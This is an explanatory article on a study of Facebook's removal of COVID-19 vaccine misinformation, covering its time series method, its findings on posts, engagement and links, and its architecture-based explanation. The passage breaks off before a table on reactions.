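# David Broniatowski's research on Facebook's removal of COVID-19 vaccine misinformation

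## The removal policies and how the study measured their effect

In *The efficacy of Facebook's vaccine misinformation policies and architecture* (2023), Broniatowski, Simons and colleagues asked whether Facebook's removal of vaccine misinformation during the COVID-19 pandemic reduced anti-vaccine content and users' engagement with what remained. They found that the number of posts in anti-vaccine pages and groups fell below the level predicted by the previous year's trend, but engagement with those posts showed no sustained fall. They attributed the lack of a sustained fall to Facebook's design.

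David Broniatowski, who led the study, is a systems engineer, someone who studies how the parts of a large designed system fit together. He was an associate professor at George Washington University at the time of publication, according to GW Today's *Facebook's Design Makes It Unable to Control Misinformation* (2023). His co-authors were Lorien Abroms and Jiayan Gu, who worked in public health at the same university, Amelia Jamison, who worked in health behavior at Johns Hopkins, and Joseph Simons of the US Department of Health and Human Services. The Knight Foundation and the National Science Foundation paid for the research. Broniatowski declared consulting fees from Merck for two expert forums on vaccine confidence and a speaking honorarium from the United Nations Shot@Life Foundation. His co-authors declared no competing interests. Merck sells vaccines, so the fees are relevant to the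 study's subject, but they have little bearing on the direction of its result.

### Pages, groups and remedies

Facebook had 2.80 billion monthly active users in December 2020. A page is a public profile for a cause, brand or person, and only its administrators can post there. A group is a forum where any member can post. A page can serve as a group's administrator. Below, "venue" means either a page or a group. Posts from either reach people through the newsfeed, the ranked stream that Facebook shows each user.

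The ranking depends partly on engagement, which is the sum of a post's shares, comments, likes and other reactions, but not its views. The researchers therefore used engagement to judge the policies, counting them as effective if engagement with anti-vaccine content fell relative to the earlier trend.

A platform can take down unwanted posts, pages, groups or accounts, which the authors call a hard remedy. A soft remedy leaves the content up but labels it or ranks it lower.

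### From labels to removals

Before the pandemic, Facebook used soft remedies against vaccine misinformation, and in March 2019 it pledged to reduce its distribution. In October 2020, it began rejecting advertisements that discouraged vaccination but still allowed ordinary posts with the same message, according to Popular Information's *There is no vaccine for misinformation*.

Facebook adopted a two-tier policy on false claims about COVID-19 in March 2020, according to the D.C. Office of the Attorney General (2024), which investigated how the company (Meta since October 2021) had described its policies to consumers. Facebook would remove false claims that could contribute to imminent physical harm. It would send other false claims to outside fact-checkers, then label and demote whatever they rated false. In *An Update on Our Work to Keep People Informed and Limit Misinformation*, Facebook's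 vice president for integrity reported that by April the company had removed hundreds of thousands of items, such as claims that drinking bleach cures the virus, and had put warnings on about 40 million posts in March (Rosen, 2020).

The study uses November 2020 as its starting point. On 18 November Facebook removed "Stop Mandatory Vaccination", one of the platform's largest anti-vaccine pages. Broniatowski and colleagues report that it had more than 360,000 members, while Popular Information counted 168,000 followers. Popular Information's reporters had asked Facebook about the page a few hours before the removal, which the company justified under its policy on QAnon, a conspiracy-theory movement. Facebook had widened that policy into a general ban on 6 October, partly because, it said, QAnon networks would build an audience with one message and then switch to another (Axios' *Facebook bans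 QAnon across all its platforms*, 2020). That November Facebook also removed a page belonging to the anti-vaccine broadcaster Del Bigtree, under its physical-harm rule, after he told people to expose themselves to the virus on purpose (Media Matters' *After Facebook banned a prominent anti-vaxxer's page for spreading dangerous medical misinformation*).

Neither removal was based on a rule about vaccines. Facebook announced such a rule on 3 December 2020, saying it would remove false claims about the safety, effectiveness, ingredients and side effects of COVID-19 vaccines, such as the claim that they contain microchips. The rule extended an existing one on physical harm, under which the company had already removed 12 million posts from Facebook and Instagram, according to MPR News' *Facebook bans debunked claims about COVID-19 vaccines* (2020). On 8 February 2021 Facebook extended the rule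 to vaccines in general, banning claims such as that vaccines cause autism or that catching a disease is safer than getting the vaccine against it. Venues that repeatedly shared banned claims now risked removal, and some group administrators temporarily had to approve every post. Claims outside the list were still subject to fact-checking, labels and demotion, so Facebook was using hard remedies in addition to soft ones.

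Broniatowski and his coauthors call the year before 15 November 2020 "prepolicy" and use its trend to estimate what would have happened without hard remedies. But Facebook had been removing some COVID-19 claims for nearly eight months of that year. Strictly, then, the study compares a milder regime with a harsher one, and its baseline already includes any effect the earlier removals had on anti-vaccine venues.

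### Choosing the venues

The data came from CrowdTangle, a Facebook tool that let researchers search and download posts from public pages and groups, with their engagement counts. On 15 November 2020 the team searched it for posts containing any of nine words, among them "vaccine", "vaxxed" and "jab". Some results were about guns or pets, so they searched again, excluding posts with words such as "gun", "dog" and "kennel". CrowdTangle capped downloads at roughly 300,000 posts, and the search hit that cap for both pages and groups. The results went back to 7 September for pages and 1 July for groups. The search found 73,438 pages and 57,485 groups.

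Many of these had mentioned vaccines only in passing. The authors kept venues that had "vacc", "vax" or "jab" in their names or were in the top percentile for vaccine posts (at least 44 for a page, 58 for a group). That left 1,231 pages and 773 groups, including news organizations. Next they downloaded the most recent posts from these venues and kept only the venues where at least 20% of the posts contained "vacc" or "vax". They chose the 20% threshold by inspection and report that a lower one only added venues that the next step would have removed.

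Gu and Jamison did that step by hand, independently labeling every remaining venue as pro-vaccine, anti-vaccine or other. They based each label on the venue's "about" section or, if that was blank, on its title, images and recent posts. Their Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement between coders after correcting for chance, was 0.88. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement. They settled the remaining differences by discussion and dropped the venues labeled "other". The table shows the resulting English-language sample.

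| Venues | Number | Posts, 15 Nov 2019 to 15 Nov 2020 | Posts, 16 Nov 2020 to 28 Feb 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-vaccine pages | 114 | 86,893 | 110,093 |
| Pro-vaccine pages | 102 | 32,198 | 67,522 |
| Anti-vaccine groups | 92 | 163,095 | 231,788 |
| Pro-vaccine groups | 8 | 5,324 | 13,193 |

The researchers followed these same venues until 28 February 2022 by downloading their posts repeatedly. An earlier preprint of the study, *Facebook's Architecture Undermines Vaccine Misinformation Removal Efforts* (Broniatowski, Gu and colleagues, 2022), lists thirteen download dates, with a gap between 30 November 2020 and 7 March 2021. The gap matters because posts disappear. A download of group posts on 15 November 2020 returned 264,568 items for the preceding year, while one on 16 March 2021 returned only 243,863, even though it covered the same year and four months more. Any post that appeared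 and vanished between two downloads would be missing from the data, along with its engagement. This probably makes the removals look somewhat more successful than they were, so the flaw does little to undermine a finding that engagement held up.

### Measuring change against a forecast

An interrupted time series compares what happened after an event with a projection of what would have happened without it. A *comparative* interrupted time series (CITS) then compares that difference with the same difference in a control series, here the pro-vaccine venues. A rule against anti-vaccine claims should affect only the anti-vaccine venues, while news about a vaccine trial should affect both groups.

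For each series, the researchers divided the weekly count of posts or engagements by the number of venues in the dataset that week, because new pages and groups had formed during the year. They then took the logarithm, which reduces the influence of extreme weeks and turns ratios into differences. They fitted an ARIMA (autoregressive integrated moving average) model to the 52 weeks before the cutoff. This type of model forecasts a series from its past values and past errors. If a test showed that a series drifted over time, they modeled its week-to-week changes instead. They used software to choose how many past values and errors to include, based on a standard criterion that rewards fit and penalizes complexity.

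The fitted model then generated 1,000 simulated futures. Each has its own average over the months after the cutoff, and these 1,000 averages have a mean, $\hat\mu$, and a standard deviation, $\hat\sigma$. If $\bar y$ is the average that the authors actually observed, the policy gap for one series is $\bar y-\hat\mu$. The last step subtracts the pro-vaccine gap from the anti-vaccine gap and divides by the combined uncertainty:

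$$Z=\frac{(\bar y_{\text{anti}}-\hat\mu_{\text{anti}})-(\bar y_{\text{pro}}-\hat\mu_{\text{pro}})}{\sqrt{\hat\sigma_{\text{anti}}^2+\hat\sigma_{\text{pro}}^2}}$$

In an invented example, if the model forecasts 100 weekly posts per page for both anti-vaccine and pro-vaccine pages, and the observed figures are 50 and 80, the gaps on the log scale are ln 0.5 = −0.69 and ln 0.8 = −0.22, which differ by −0.47. With standard deviations of 0.12 and 0.16, the denominator is √(0.0144 + 0.0256) = 0.20, and Z = −0.47 / 0.20 = −2.35. This is beyond −1.96, the conventional 5% threshold, so the difference is statistically significant. Undoing the logarithm turns −0.47 into a ratio of 0.625 (0.5 divided by 0.8), with a 95% confidence interval from 0.42 to 0.92.

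If both standard deviations were three times as large, the ratio would still be 0.625, but Z would be −0.78 and the interval would run from 0.19 to 2.03, which includes both an 81% drop and a doubling. When a series is this hard to forecast, a non-significant result is very little evidence about whether anything changed.

The authors report such comparisons of counts as risk ratios, where 1 means no change. For proportions, such as the share of posts with a certain kind of link, they use a logit transform instead of the logarithm and report odds ratios.

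A risk ratio below 1 means fewer posts than forecast, but not necessarily fewer than before. According to the totals in the table, the anti-vaccine pages together published about 1,660 posts a week in the year before the cutoff and about 1,640 a week after it. Weekly posts in the anti-vaccine groups rose from about 3,100 to about 3,450. Any decrease the method finds in these venues therefore depends heavily on the forecast and on dividing by the number of venues.

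Broniatowski and colleagues prefer this design to the more familiar difference-in-differences method because it does not require the policies to have had a constant effect or a phase-in period of known length. Facebook had warned that enforcement would take time, and it may have removed content in waves. However, the main estimate is a single average over more than fifteen months, so a sharp early drop and a later rebound can cancel out.

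### Weak points of the design

The subtraction isolates the policies' effect only if pro-vaccine venues respond to outside events as anti-vaccine venues do. Broniatowski and colleagues argue that they should, since both contain people who are motivated to post about vaccines and who follow the same news. The vaccine rollout casts considerable doubt on this argument. It began in December 2020, the month of the first vaccine rule, and gave the two sides different things to talk about. Supporters could announce clinics and appointments, while opponents could share reports of side effects. If the rollout raised engagement more in anti-vaccine venues, it could have hidden a substantial drop caused by the removals. If it raised engagement more in pro-vaccine venues, the comparison would overstate how much the policies reduced anti-vaccine engagement.

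The control venues also needed to be unaffected by the policies, but they may not have been, because posts in pro-vaccine pages fell below forecast too. The authors accept that this could reflect either an outside event or removals of both pro- and anti-vaccine content. If removals were the cause, subtracting the pro-vaccine gap excludes part of the effect that the study set out to measure.

The control for groups consists of only eight pro-vaccine groups, which together produced about 100 posts a week in the prepolicy year, compared with about 3,100 in the anti-vaccine groups. One busy administrator could therefore shift the benchmark. The forecasts are also long for the data behind them, projecting 67 weeks from a single year that includes the outbreak of the pandemic. No model can learn from one year which ups and downs recur every year.

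The formula's denominator treats the two forecast errors as independent, which is a cautious assumption. If the same news pushes both series in the same direction, part of the error cancels in the subtraction, and the true uncertainty is smaller than the formula gives.

CrowdTangle left out private accounts and posts restricted to particular followers, and the authors make no claims about such spaces. It provided data on engagement but not views, so people who read a post without engaging with it are not counted. The data also cannot distinguish many users from a few very active ones, although a user can react to a given post only once, and only administrators post in pages. The sampling filters further limited the study by selecting venues devoted to vaccines. In November 2020, Popular Information found false vaccine claims on pages that covered more topics and had larger audiences, such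 as WorldTruth.TV, which had 1.7 million followers. A page like that enters the sample only if a fifth of its recent posts mention vaccines.

The authors ran five sets of robustness checks. They used daily instead of weekly data, analyzed comments, shares and reactions separately, and tried other statistical models for sorting posts into topics. The results largely held, most clearly for reactions. These checks help rule out results that depend on how the data were handled, but they cannot separate the effect of the policies from that of the vaccine rollout.

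As a harder test, Broniatowski and colleagues moved the policy date, trying dates from August 2020, when Facebook first acted against QAnon, to 8 February 2021. They concluded that none explained the data better than 18 November. In the preprint, which used a somewhat different significance test, posts in anti-vaccine groups fell well below forecast at every date. Engagement in those groups was above forecast when the cutoff was in August, October or November, but about 70% below when it was 27 December or 8 February, because the model then predicted a recovery that did not happen. The researchers judged their overall conclusions unchanged, although the direction of the engagement result for groups depends on the date.

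As a final check, the authors drew a second sample in July 2021 by the same procedure, and they report that it largely reproduced their findings. Unlike the original sample, it could include venues founded after the first search, and it contained 70 pro-vaccine groups instead of eight. Many of these groups grew out of the vaccine rollout, including "vaccine hunter" groups that helped people find doses. The authors could find no posts from before 15 November 2020 for 40 of the 70, which leaves at most 30 with prepolicy data for projecting a trend.

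## What happened to posts, engagement and misinformation

By 28 February 2022, 37 of the 114 anti-vaccine pages and 28 of the 92 anti-vaccine groups had disappeared from Facebook, as had 12 of the 102 pro-vaccine pages and three of the eight pro-vaccine groups. Broniatowski and colleagues count all of these as removals and estimate that anti-vaccine pages and groups were 2.13 times as likely to be removed as pro-vaccine ones (95% confidence interval 1.70 to 2.66). The raw removal rates, 32% and 14%, give a slightly higher ratio of 2.3. The higher anti-vaccine rate comes entirely from pages. A larger share of pro-vaccine groups than anti-vaccine groups disappeared, although eight pro-vaccine groups are too few to support any conclusion.

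In the preprint, the team identified lost venues by comparing successive downloads. They could not distinguish pages that Facebook took down from pages that administrators deleted, and such deletions may account for some of the pro-vaccine losses. Pages that presented themselves as concerned with vaccine safety or conspiracy theories disappeared first, before March 2021, and venues about civil liberties disappeared more often after that. Five anti-vaccine groups switched from public to private. About two thirds of the anti-vaccine venues survived the whole period.

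### Posts

The table gives the study's main risk ratios against forecast, with 95% confidence intervals in parentheses.

| Measure | Anti-vaccine | Pro-vaccine | Anti-vaccine relative to pro-vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts in pages | 0.49 (0.45–0.53) | 0.72 (0.67–0.76) | 0.68 (0.61–0.76) |
| Posts in groups | 0.32 (0.27–0.38) | 1.15 (0.92–1.45) | 0.28 (0.21–0.37) |
| Engagement in pages | 0.73 (0.28–1.90) | 0.78 (0.69–0.88) | 0.94 (0.36–2.45) |
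| Engagement in groups | 1.33 (1.05–1.69) | 1.09 (0.97–1.23) | 1.22 (0.94–1.56) |

Anti-vaccine pages had 51% fewer posts than forecast, while pro-vaccine pages had 28% fewer. The policies might therefore explain a 32% drop in anti-vaccine pages beyond whatever affected both sides (0.49 / 0.72 = 0.68). Anti-vaccine groups had 68% fewer posts than forecast, while pro-vaccine groups had 15% more, so the equivalent drop was 72% (0.32 / 1.15 = 0.28).

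Broniatowski and his colleagues also invert these ratios and write that posts on anti-vaccine pages decreased 1.47 times more than those on pro-vaccine pages (1 divided by 0.68). CIDRAP's *Facebook's policy on anti-COVID vaccine content didn't stop users from finding it*, a news report on the study, rounds this to 1.5. The wording is easy to misread, because a 51% fall is about 1.8 times as large as a 28% fall.

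The figure for groups calls for more caution than its narrow interval suggests. These groups posted slightly more per week after the cutoff than before it, so the forecast must have been roughly three times the previous year's average, presumably because posting had risen during 2020 and the model projected that the higher level would continue. Some of that increase might have faded without any removals. The result for pages depends less on the increase lasting, since the forecast there was about twice the earlier average.

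### Engagement

Engagement in anti-vaccine pages averaged 27% below forecast, but the interval runs from 72% below to 90% above. Relative to pro-vaccine pages, the estimate is close to no change (a ratio of 0.94), with an equally wide interval. Engagement would have had to fall more than about 60% below forecast for the test to detect a decline. The page result is therefore poor evidence that removal had no effect, since the removals could have halved engagement, done nothing, or been followed by a large rise.

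Engagement with pro-vaccine pages, by contrast, fell by a statistically significant 22%. One of the paper's figure captions describes this engagement as consistent with the earlier trend, but the interval in the results table excludes 1.

The result for groups is more informative because, if the model is right, it makes a large fall in engagement unlikely. Engagement in anti-vaccine groups was 33% above forecast, with an interval from 5% to 69% above. Relative to pro-vaccine groups, the excess was 22% and no longer significant, but the lower end of the interval was only 6% below no change. These intervals cover only the uncertainty within the model. In the date checks, moving the cutoff six weeks later turned the excess into a shortfall of about 70%, far outside the interval.

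Both results are also measured against a trend that was probably downward. In the preprint, Broniatowski and his colleagues observed that weekly engagement tended to decline even before the cutoff, perhaps because of Facebook's earlier soft remedies. They estimated that engagement per post was shrinking by 1.8% a week in pages and 3% a week in groups. At 3% a week, 100 engagements per post become 13 after 67 weeks. Engagement can therefore exceed a forecast based on this trend and still be well below its 2020 level.

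Some public statements about the study missed this. Lorien Abroms, the senior author, said in a university news release that people were "equally likely to engage" with vaccine misinformation before and after the removals, a remark that CIDRAP repeated. The study compared engagement with a projected trend, not with its earlier level, and for pages it could not establish that engagement matched even the trend. In Vox's *How Covid misinformation stayed one step ahead of Facebook* (2023), Broniatowski took the lack of change in engagement with the remaining content as a sign that people "want this stuff". That may be so, but failing to detect a change is weak evidence for it.

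The average remaining post appears to have drawn more engagement than forecast. Dividing the engagement ratio by the post ratio gives about 1.5 for pages and 4.2 for groups. Users may have turned their attention to the posts that were left. Or the missing posts may have been mostly ones that few people would have reacted to anyway, in which case the anti-vaccine venues would have lost little engagement when they were removed.

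The total also combines kinds of engagement that changed differently. In the preprint, shares on anti-vaccine pages were 74% below forecast, comments 49% below and reactions 28% below. In anti-vaccine groups, comments were 82% below forecast while reactions were 83% above. Sharing a post puts it in front of new people more directly than liking it does, so a large drop in shares would be a partial success for the policies even if reactions did not fall. These figures come from the preprint's less reliable statistical test (discussed below), but they deserve more attention than the published paper gives them.

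Engagement in the second sample's anti-vaccine groups was comparable to prepolicy levels, and Broniatowski and colleagues infer that the policies may have shifted engagement instead of reducing it. Of the 69 anti-vaccine groups in this sample, 47 were not in the first one, and the team could find no posts from before the cutoff for 19 of those. But the sample came from a search for active groups in July 2021, so it includes groups that survived or flourished and misses those that had already gone. It shows that anti-vaccine groups with plenty of engagement still existed, but not that people from the removed groups had joined them, which would require data on individual users.

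Some anti-vaccine activity may also have moved to places the study didn't track, which would make the policies look more effective than they were. Mor Naaman, an information scientist at Cornell Tech, made this point about an early version of the study in *Researchers find evidence Facebook policy to prevent vaccine misinformation produced only temporary progress* (Hendrix, 2022). He said that only Facebook's own data could show how much activity had moved to private groups or other channels. Renée DiResta of the Stanford Internet Observatory, which studies the abuse of online platforms, told Hendrix that anti-vaccine talk was moving from dedicated groups into general right-wing ones. The study's sampling procedure would exclude most of these general groups.

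### What the remaining posts discussed

To find out whether the surviving content had become less misleading, the researchers used a structural topic model, a statistical method that identifies topics as sets of words that tend to occur together and treats each post as a mixture of topics. The model allows the wording of a topic to differ between anti-vaccine and pro-vaccine posts, so the two versions can be compared. The researchers applied it to the text of 268,875 unique English anti-vaccine posts and 76,954 pro-vaccine ones, including text from images and link previews. An algorithm set the number of topics at 61.

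Three of the authors then independently labeled each topic from a cloud of its most frequent words. Their labels were very close or similar for 53 of the 61 topics. They also judged whether Facebook's published rules potentially prohibited each topic's content, agreeing on 52 and settling the other nine by discussion. They compared each topic's weekly share of posts with a forecast, as they had done with post counts, and adjusted the results for the large number of comparisons.

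In anti-vaccine pages, several potentially prohibited topics took up a larger share than forecast. The largest increase among these was in claims of severe adverse reactions to COVID-19 vaccines, with an odds ratio of 1.41 (1.05 to 1.90). If a topic had made up 5% of posts, an odds ratio of 1.41 would bring it to about 7%. The odds also rose for:

- claims that vaccines harm children's immunity (1.34)
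- promotion of alternative medicine (1.32)
- claims that toxic ingredients damage immunity (1.24)
- reports of hospitalization and death (1.23)

The paper's only correction was to the interval for the last of these. The original version gave it as "1.80 to 1.38", which is impossible because the lower limit exceeds the upper one. The journal corrected it to 1.09 to 1.38 on 2 November 2023. The mistake was a transcription error and changed no finding.

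Posts about school vaccine mandates grew more than posts about any of these topics (2.02), and posts about other mandates also grew (1.21). Conspiracy theories made up a smaller share of posts in pages than forecast, so posts shifted toward safety claims and mandates but not toward every kind of misinformation.

However, the coders judged topics, not individual posts. A truthful account of a rare side effect and a report of an invented death can fall under the same topic, and the model cannot separate them. Broniatowski and colleagues write that anti-vaccine content became "more misinformative". Their topic evidence for this is that more of it dealt with subjects on which Facebook banned certain claims.

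Posts about severe reactions made up a larger share of posts in anti-vaccine pages than expected, but by a rough calculation there were still some 30% fewer of them than the trends implied. Total posts in these pages ran at 0.49 of forecast, and multiplying this by 1.41 to account for the larger share gives about 0.69.

The vaccine rollout complicates the topic results more than the study's other results. Hardly anyone outside a clinical trial had received a COVID-19 vaccine before the cutoff, so a forecast based on the previous year could not account for how much people would later say about its side effects. Discussion of COVID-19 vaccines surged on both sides. In the preprint, which modeled the two sides separately, the topic of severe reactions and deaths reached about three times its forecast share in anti-vaccine pages. Posts promoting COVID-19 vaccines and boosters also reached about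 three times their forecast share in pro-vaccine pages, and more than seven times in pro-vaccine groups.

The published comparison leads to a similar conclusion for groups. Several misleading topics increased in anti-vaccine groups, but the corresponding topics increased significantly more in pro-vaccine groups, and the authors accept that the policies probably did not cause the rise. Among pages, safety topics grew more on the anti-vaccine side. The authors suggest that page administrators favored claims that Facebook's rules did not yet cover. They also allow that hesitant users may have wanted information about a new vaccine before anyone had debunked specific false claims, which fits the data too.

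### Low-credibility and partisan links

The researchers also assessed quality without the topic model, by looking at which websites posts linked to. They checked these sites against Iffy.news, a list of publishers that the rating site Media Bias/Fact Check scores "low" or "very low" for factual reporting. The list covers whole publishers, so an accurate article on a listed site still counts as low-credibility. The team used the list as it stood on 30 April 2022, two months after the study period ended. If the list left out sites that had closed by then, it would undercount low-credibility links in the earlier year and bias the comparison toward an increase.

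In anti-vaccine pages, the share of posts with low-credibility links did not change overall (odds ratio 1.00, interval 0.96 to 1.04), because it rose between February and mid-September 2021 and then fell. The fall began around the time of press reports based on internal Facebook documents leaked by the whistleblower Frances Haugen. Broniatowski and his colleagues wonder whether the publicity led Facebook to act against such links, which they label after-the-fact speculation. In groups, the odds that a post contained such a link were 1.21 times the forecast (interval 1.02 to 1.42).

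Engagement with these links changed much more. On pages, the odds that an engagement went to a post with a low-credibility link were 2.69 times the forecast (2.22 to 3.27). If such posts would otherwise have drawn 10% of engagement, that odds ratio would raise their share to 23%. If total engagement was 27% below forecast, the central estimate, engagement with these posts would still be about two thirds higher than forecast. Engagement with them would have fallen below forecast only if total engagement was near the bottom of its interval.

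This is the study's most troubling result for Facebook's policies because it concerns attention to unreliable sources and the estimate is fairly precise. But it has no control, since such links were too rare in pro-vaccine venues to analyze, so the policies' effect can't be separated from the rollout's. Groups showed no comparable change (odds ratio 1.07, interval 0.49 to 2.31).

Links also became more partisan. The odds that a post linked to a site with a marked left- or right-wing bias were 1.35 times the forecast in anti-vaccine pages and 1.51 times the forecast in anti-vaccine groups. On a nine-point scale from far left to far right, the average rated link in anti-vaccine pages was 0.28 points to the right of its forecast, and the average in pro-vaccine pages was 0.09 points to the left. The gap between them was 0.37 points wider than forecast (0.26 to 0.47).

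When links are weighted by engagement, the gap between pages no longer changes significantly (0.03 points), while the gap between groups widens by 0.90 points (0.40 to 1.40). The group comparison again includes only eight pro-vaccine groups, and only 17% of off-platform links in groups went to publishers with a political rating, compared with 34% in pages. The rightward drift in anti-vaccine groups had also begun before the cutoff. There is thus reasonably good evidence that the gap widened in what page administrators posted, but little evidence that removals caused it.

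### From preprint to published paper

The study's findings on engagement changed between versions. In the earliest version, which Hendrix covered in February 2022, the authors dated the policy from 8 February 2021. They found that posts and engagement fell in both anti-vaccine and pro-vaccine venues and then began to recover, and they warned that Facebook's gains might be temporary. In the August 2022 preprint, they moved the cutoff to November 2020 and reported that engagement averaged 37% below forecast in anti-vaccine pages, though it repeatedly recovered, and 52% above forecast in anti-vaccine groups. The published estimates are 27% below forecast for pages and 33% above for groups.

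The more important change was in the statistical test. For the preprint, the authors squared each week's gap between forecast and observation, scaled it by the expected error and added up the results. Over 66 weeks, chance alone should give a total of about 66. The total for page engagement was 468, which they reported as highly significant. But this test assumes that the weekly errors are independent. In a long forecast they are not, because a projection that starts too high tends to stay too high, so the test counts one mistake many times. The published paper uses simulated forecasts that allow for persistent errors, and under this better test the fall in page engagement is far from significant (p = 0.52).

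The preprint reported that low-credibility links increased by 8% in pages, with no detectable change in groups. The published paper instead reported an increase in groups but not in pages. Between the two versions, Broniatowski and his colleagues changed the test and switched the measure from a share of links to a share of posts, so neither result for this modest effect looks very secure. Both versions reported a large increase in engagement with such links in pages.

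Broniatowski and his coauthors also softened their causal language between the preprint and the paper. They wrote in the preprint's abstract that Facebook's policies reduced anti-vaccine posts but "caused several perverse effects". They write in the paper's discussion that the policies "may have reduced" the number of posts and did not produce a lasting reduction in engagement.

The word "sustained" fits the preprint better than the published paper, because it suggests that engagement fell and then recovered, which is what Broniatowski and his coauthors believed they had seen in 2022. The published average cannot show when engagement fell or recovered. On its own, it is consistent with either no reduction or a substantial one that lasted the whole period.

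The evidence for a recovery is that weekly engagement repeatedly returned to the preprint's 90% forecast band. That band includes values well below the central projection and generally widens further into the forecast, so engagement could be inside it and still fall well short of the projection. In one version of the page analysis, which used raw counts without dividing by the number of venues, the preprint lists engagement as inside the band from November 2020 to January 2021, then in April, May, August, September and November 2021. By that list, engagement was outside the band again for the last three months of the study, when a lasting recovery should have been easiest to see.

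## How Facebook's design could keep removed content within reach

Broniatowski and colleagues attribute the lack of a sustained fall in engagement to Facebook's system architecture, the designed structure that determines how information can flow through the platform. They argue that when Facebook removed some anti-vaccine content, people who still wanted it could reach more of it by other routes the platform offered.

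### Flexibility as a count of paths

The theory comes from Broniatowski's earlier work with Joel Moses, a computer scientist at MIT, on how the structure of large systems affects their ability to change. Their 2014 paper, *Flexibility, Complexity, and Controllability in Large Scale Systems*, represents a system as nodes joined by links and defines its flexibility as the number of paths from the top of the system to the bottom, counting any loop only once. If one path fails, a flexible system still has others.

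In a tree, each node has exactly one parent, so only one path leads to each node at the bottom. In a layered hierarchy, a node can have several parents in the layer above it and can also link to nodes in its own layer. An open network has no ranks, and any node can link to any other.

Suppose a small platform has two pages (A and B), two groups (1 and 2) and four users. In a tree, page A runs group 1, which contains two of the users, and page B runs group 2, which contains the other two. In a layered hierarchy, both pages post in both groups, every user belongs to both groups, and the pages link to each other. Each user then has four paths that run from one page through a group, plus four that pass through both pages before reaching a group. The table shows what happens if the platform removes page A and group 1.

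| Structure | Paths to each user before | Paths to each user after | Users cut off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 1 | 0 for two users, 1 for the others | 2 |
| Layered hierarchy | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| Open network with every possible link | 3,914 | 65 | 0 |

The layered hierarchy loses seven eighths of its paths but keeps all its users.

Greater flexibility reduces control. Broniatowski and Moses found that links within a layer add paths faster than extra parents do, but also create loops that make the lines of command less clear. In a later article, *Measuring Flexibility, Descriptive Complexity, and Rework Potential in Generic System Architectures* (Broniatowski and Moses, 2016), they describe layered hierarchies as moderately flexible.

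Engineers usually want flexibility because it helps a system survive disruption. When Facebook removes content, the company itself is causing the disruption, so flexibility helps the users it is trying to stop. Broniatowski and colleagues describe Facebook as a layered system, with pages at the top, groups in the middle and users' newsfeeds at the bottom. Facebook doesn't fit this structure exactly, since users can follow a page directly without joining a group, but these shortcuts only give content more paths to newsfeeds.

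In a supplement to *Explaining Twitter’s inability to reduce vaccine misinformation during the COVID-19 pandemic*, a later study of Twitter, the researchers concluded that Facebook is probably easier to control than Twitter. They simulated networks with and without layers, using a measure that approximates the number of paths, and found that adding layers made trees more flexible and open networks less flexible.

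An earlier simulation also fits the Facebook argument only in part. In *Flexibility Due to Abstraction and Decomposition* (Broniatowski, 2017), layered freight-shipping networks withstood disruption better than modular ones when their environment changed slowly, but the layered networks responded less well to unmet demand. Networks that combined the two designs could do both if they had enough resources. The Facebook argument depends on both abilities, because anti-vaccine venues had to survive removals and serve the people those removals displaced.

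### Pages that link to other pages

Page administrators can link to one another's pages, and readers can follow those links. The team measured how often posts in anti-vaccine pages linked to another anti-vaccine page in their samples. The odds that a post contained such a link fell to 30% of the level projected from the prepolicy trend (95% confidence interval 25% to 36%). If 10% of posts would otherwise have contained such a link, about 3% did.

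Broniatowski and colleagues nevertheless do not conclude that the policies meaningfully reduced the network's flexibility, partly because the fall did not differ significantly from the change in pro-vaccine pages. But links between pro-vaccine pages were so hard to forecast that the comparison could have detected only a fall of roughly 90% or more. The comparison's interval runs from 0.03 to 3.62, so it provides little evidence either way.

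Their better reason is that the remaining links still joined the anti-vaccine pages into a single cluster, which supports the claim that the pages stayed within reach of one another. But forming a single cluster is a much weaker condition than flexibility as Broniatowski and Moses define it. A chain of ten pages, each linked only to the next, is a single cluster that splits if any page in the middle is removed. The researchers did not count paths in the Facebook study, and a large fall in links probably removed many of them.

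People also seem to have used these links less. The odds that an engagement went to a post linking to another anti-vaccine page fell to 10% of what the trend predicted, and to 17% relative to pro-vaccine pages (11% to 26%). These figures appear in the paper's results table, without discussion in the main text. Engagement is an imperfect guide to traffic because a reader can follow a link without reacting to the post. Still, this is the best evidence that removals weakened the top layer, and it has a usable control.

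In the preprint, Broniatowski and colleagues called the page network "self-healing" because the share of links between anti-vaccine pages had returned to its projected level by June 2021. The published paper drops this description and reports the average over the whole period.

### Groups that post the same links together

People can also get around removals through the middle layer by posting the same content in several groups and pages, so copies remain when Facebook deletes one. The team looked for this by measuring how quickly a link shared in one group or page appeared in another.

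To decide what counted as suspiciously quick, they downloaded recent Facebook posts on all subjects and calculated the time between successive shares of the same link. Two overlapping patterns fitted these gaps best, a fast one averaging 9.95 seconds and a slow one averaging 227.45 seconds. Each pattern follows an exponential distribution, in which short gaps are the most common and longer ones become steadily rarer. With equal weight on both, the two curves cross at

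$$t=\frac{\ln(227.45/9.95)}{1/9.95-1/227.45}\approx 32.6\text{ seconds}.$$

A gap under 33 seconds is therefore more likely to come from the fast pattern, but the slow pattern would still produce one 13.34% of the time. If two venues shared 100 of the same links, the slow pattern alone would produce about 13 quick matches, so the researchers counted the pair as coordinated only if it had significantly more. Cutoffs from 25 to 41 seconds gave similar results.

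The same link appearing in several groups in quick succession can be a sign of a network of fake accounts, which Facebook prohibits, but one enthusiast pasting the link into five groups would produce the same pattern. The difference matters little to the theory that Facebook's design could keep removed content within reach, because the copies remain in either case. Many of the links led to anti-vaccine pages and websites, YouTube videos, or petitions against mandatory vaccination.

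After the cutoff, the odds that two shares in anti-vaccine venues were nearly simultaneous fell to 41% of the level expected from the trend (37% to 46%). Pro-vaccine venues could not serve as a control because they had shown no such behavior for several months before mid-August 2020. The removals also split the network of coordinated venues, though not the network of pages, into separate pieces. New groups then appear to have reconnected the pieces.

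This reconnection is the study's most direct evidence for flexibility, since new connections formed after old ones had gone. The evidence depends on the second sample, from July 2021, which was bound to include some new groups, and the study does not estimate how many would have formed and joined the network without any removals. In the preprint, coordinated posting averaged 54% below its projection but returned to the projected level by January 2022. That recovery took more than a year, so on these figures the removals disrupted coordination for most of the study period.

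### Reactions and the newsfeed

Facebook's ranking formula reportedly weighted reactions differently. In September 2020 the company cut the weight of "angry" to zero because it associated that reaction with toxic content and misinformation. Broniatowski and colleagues suspected that anti-vaccine users might then favor reactions that still counted, or that producers might choose posts likely to attract those reactions.

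The table shows that the data moved in that direction. Each figure is an odds ratio comparing a reaction's share of all engagement with the share expected from the trend. The 95% confidence intervals are in parentheses.

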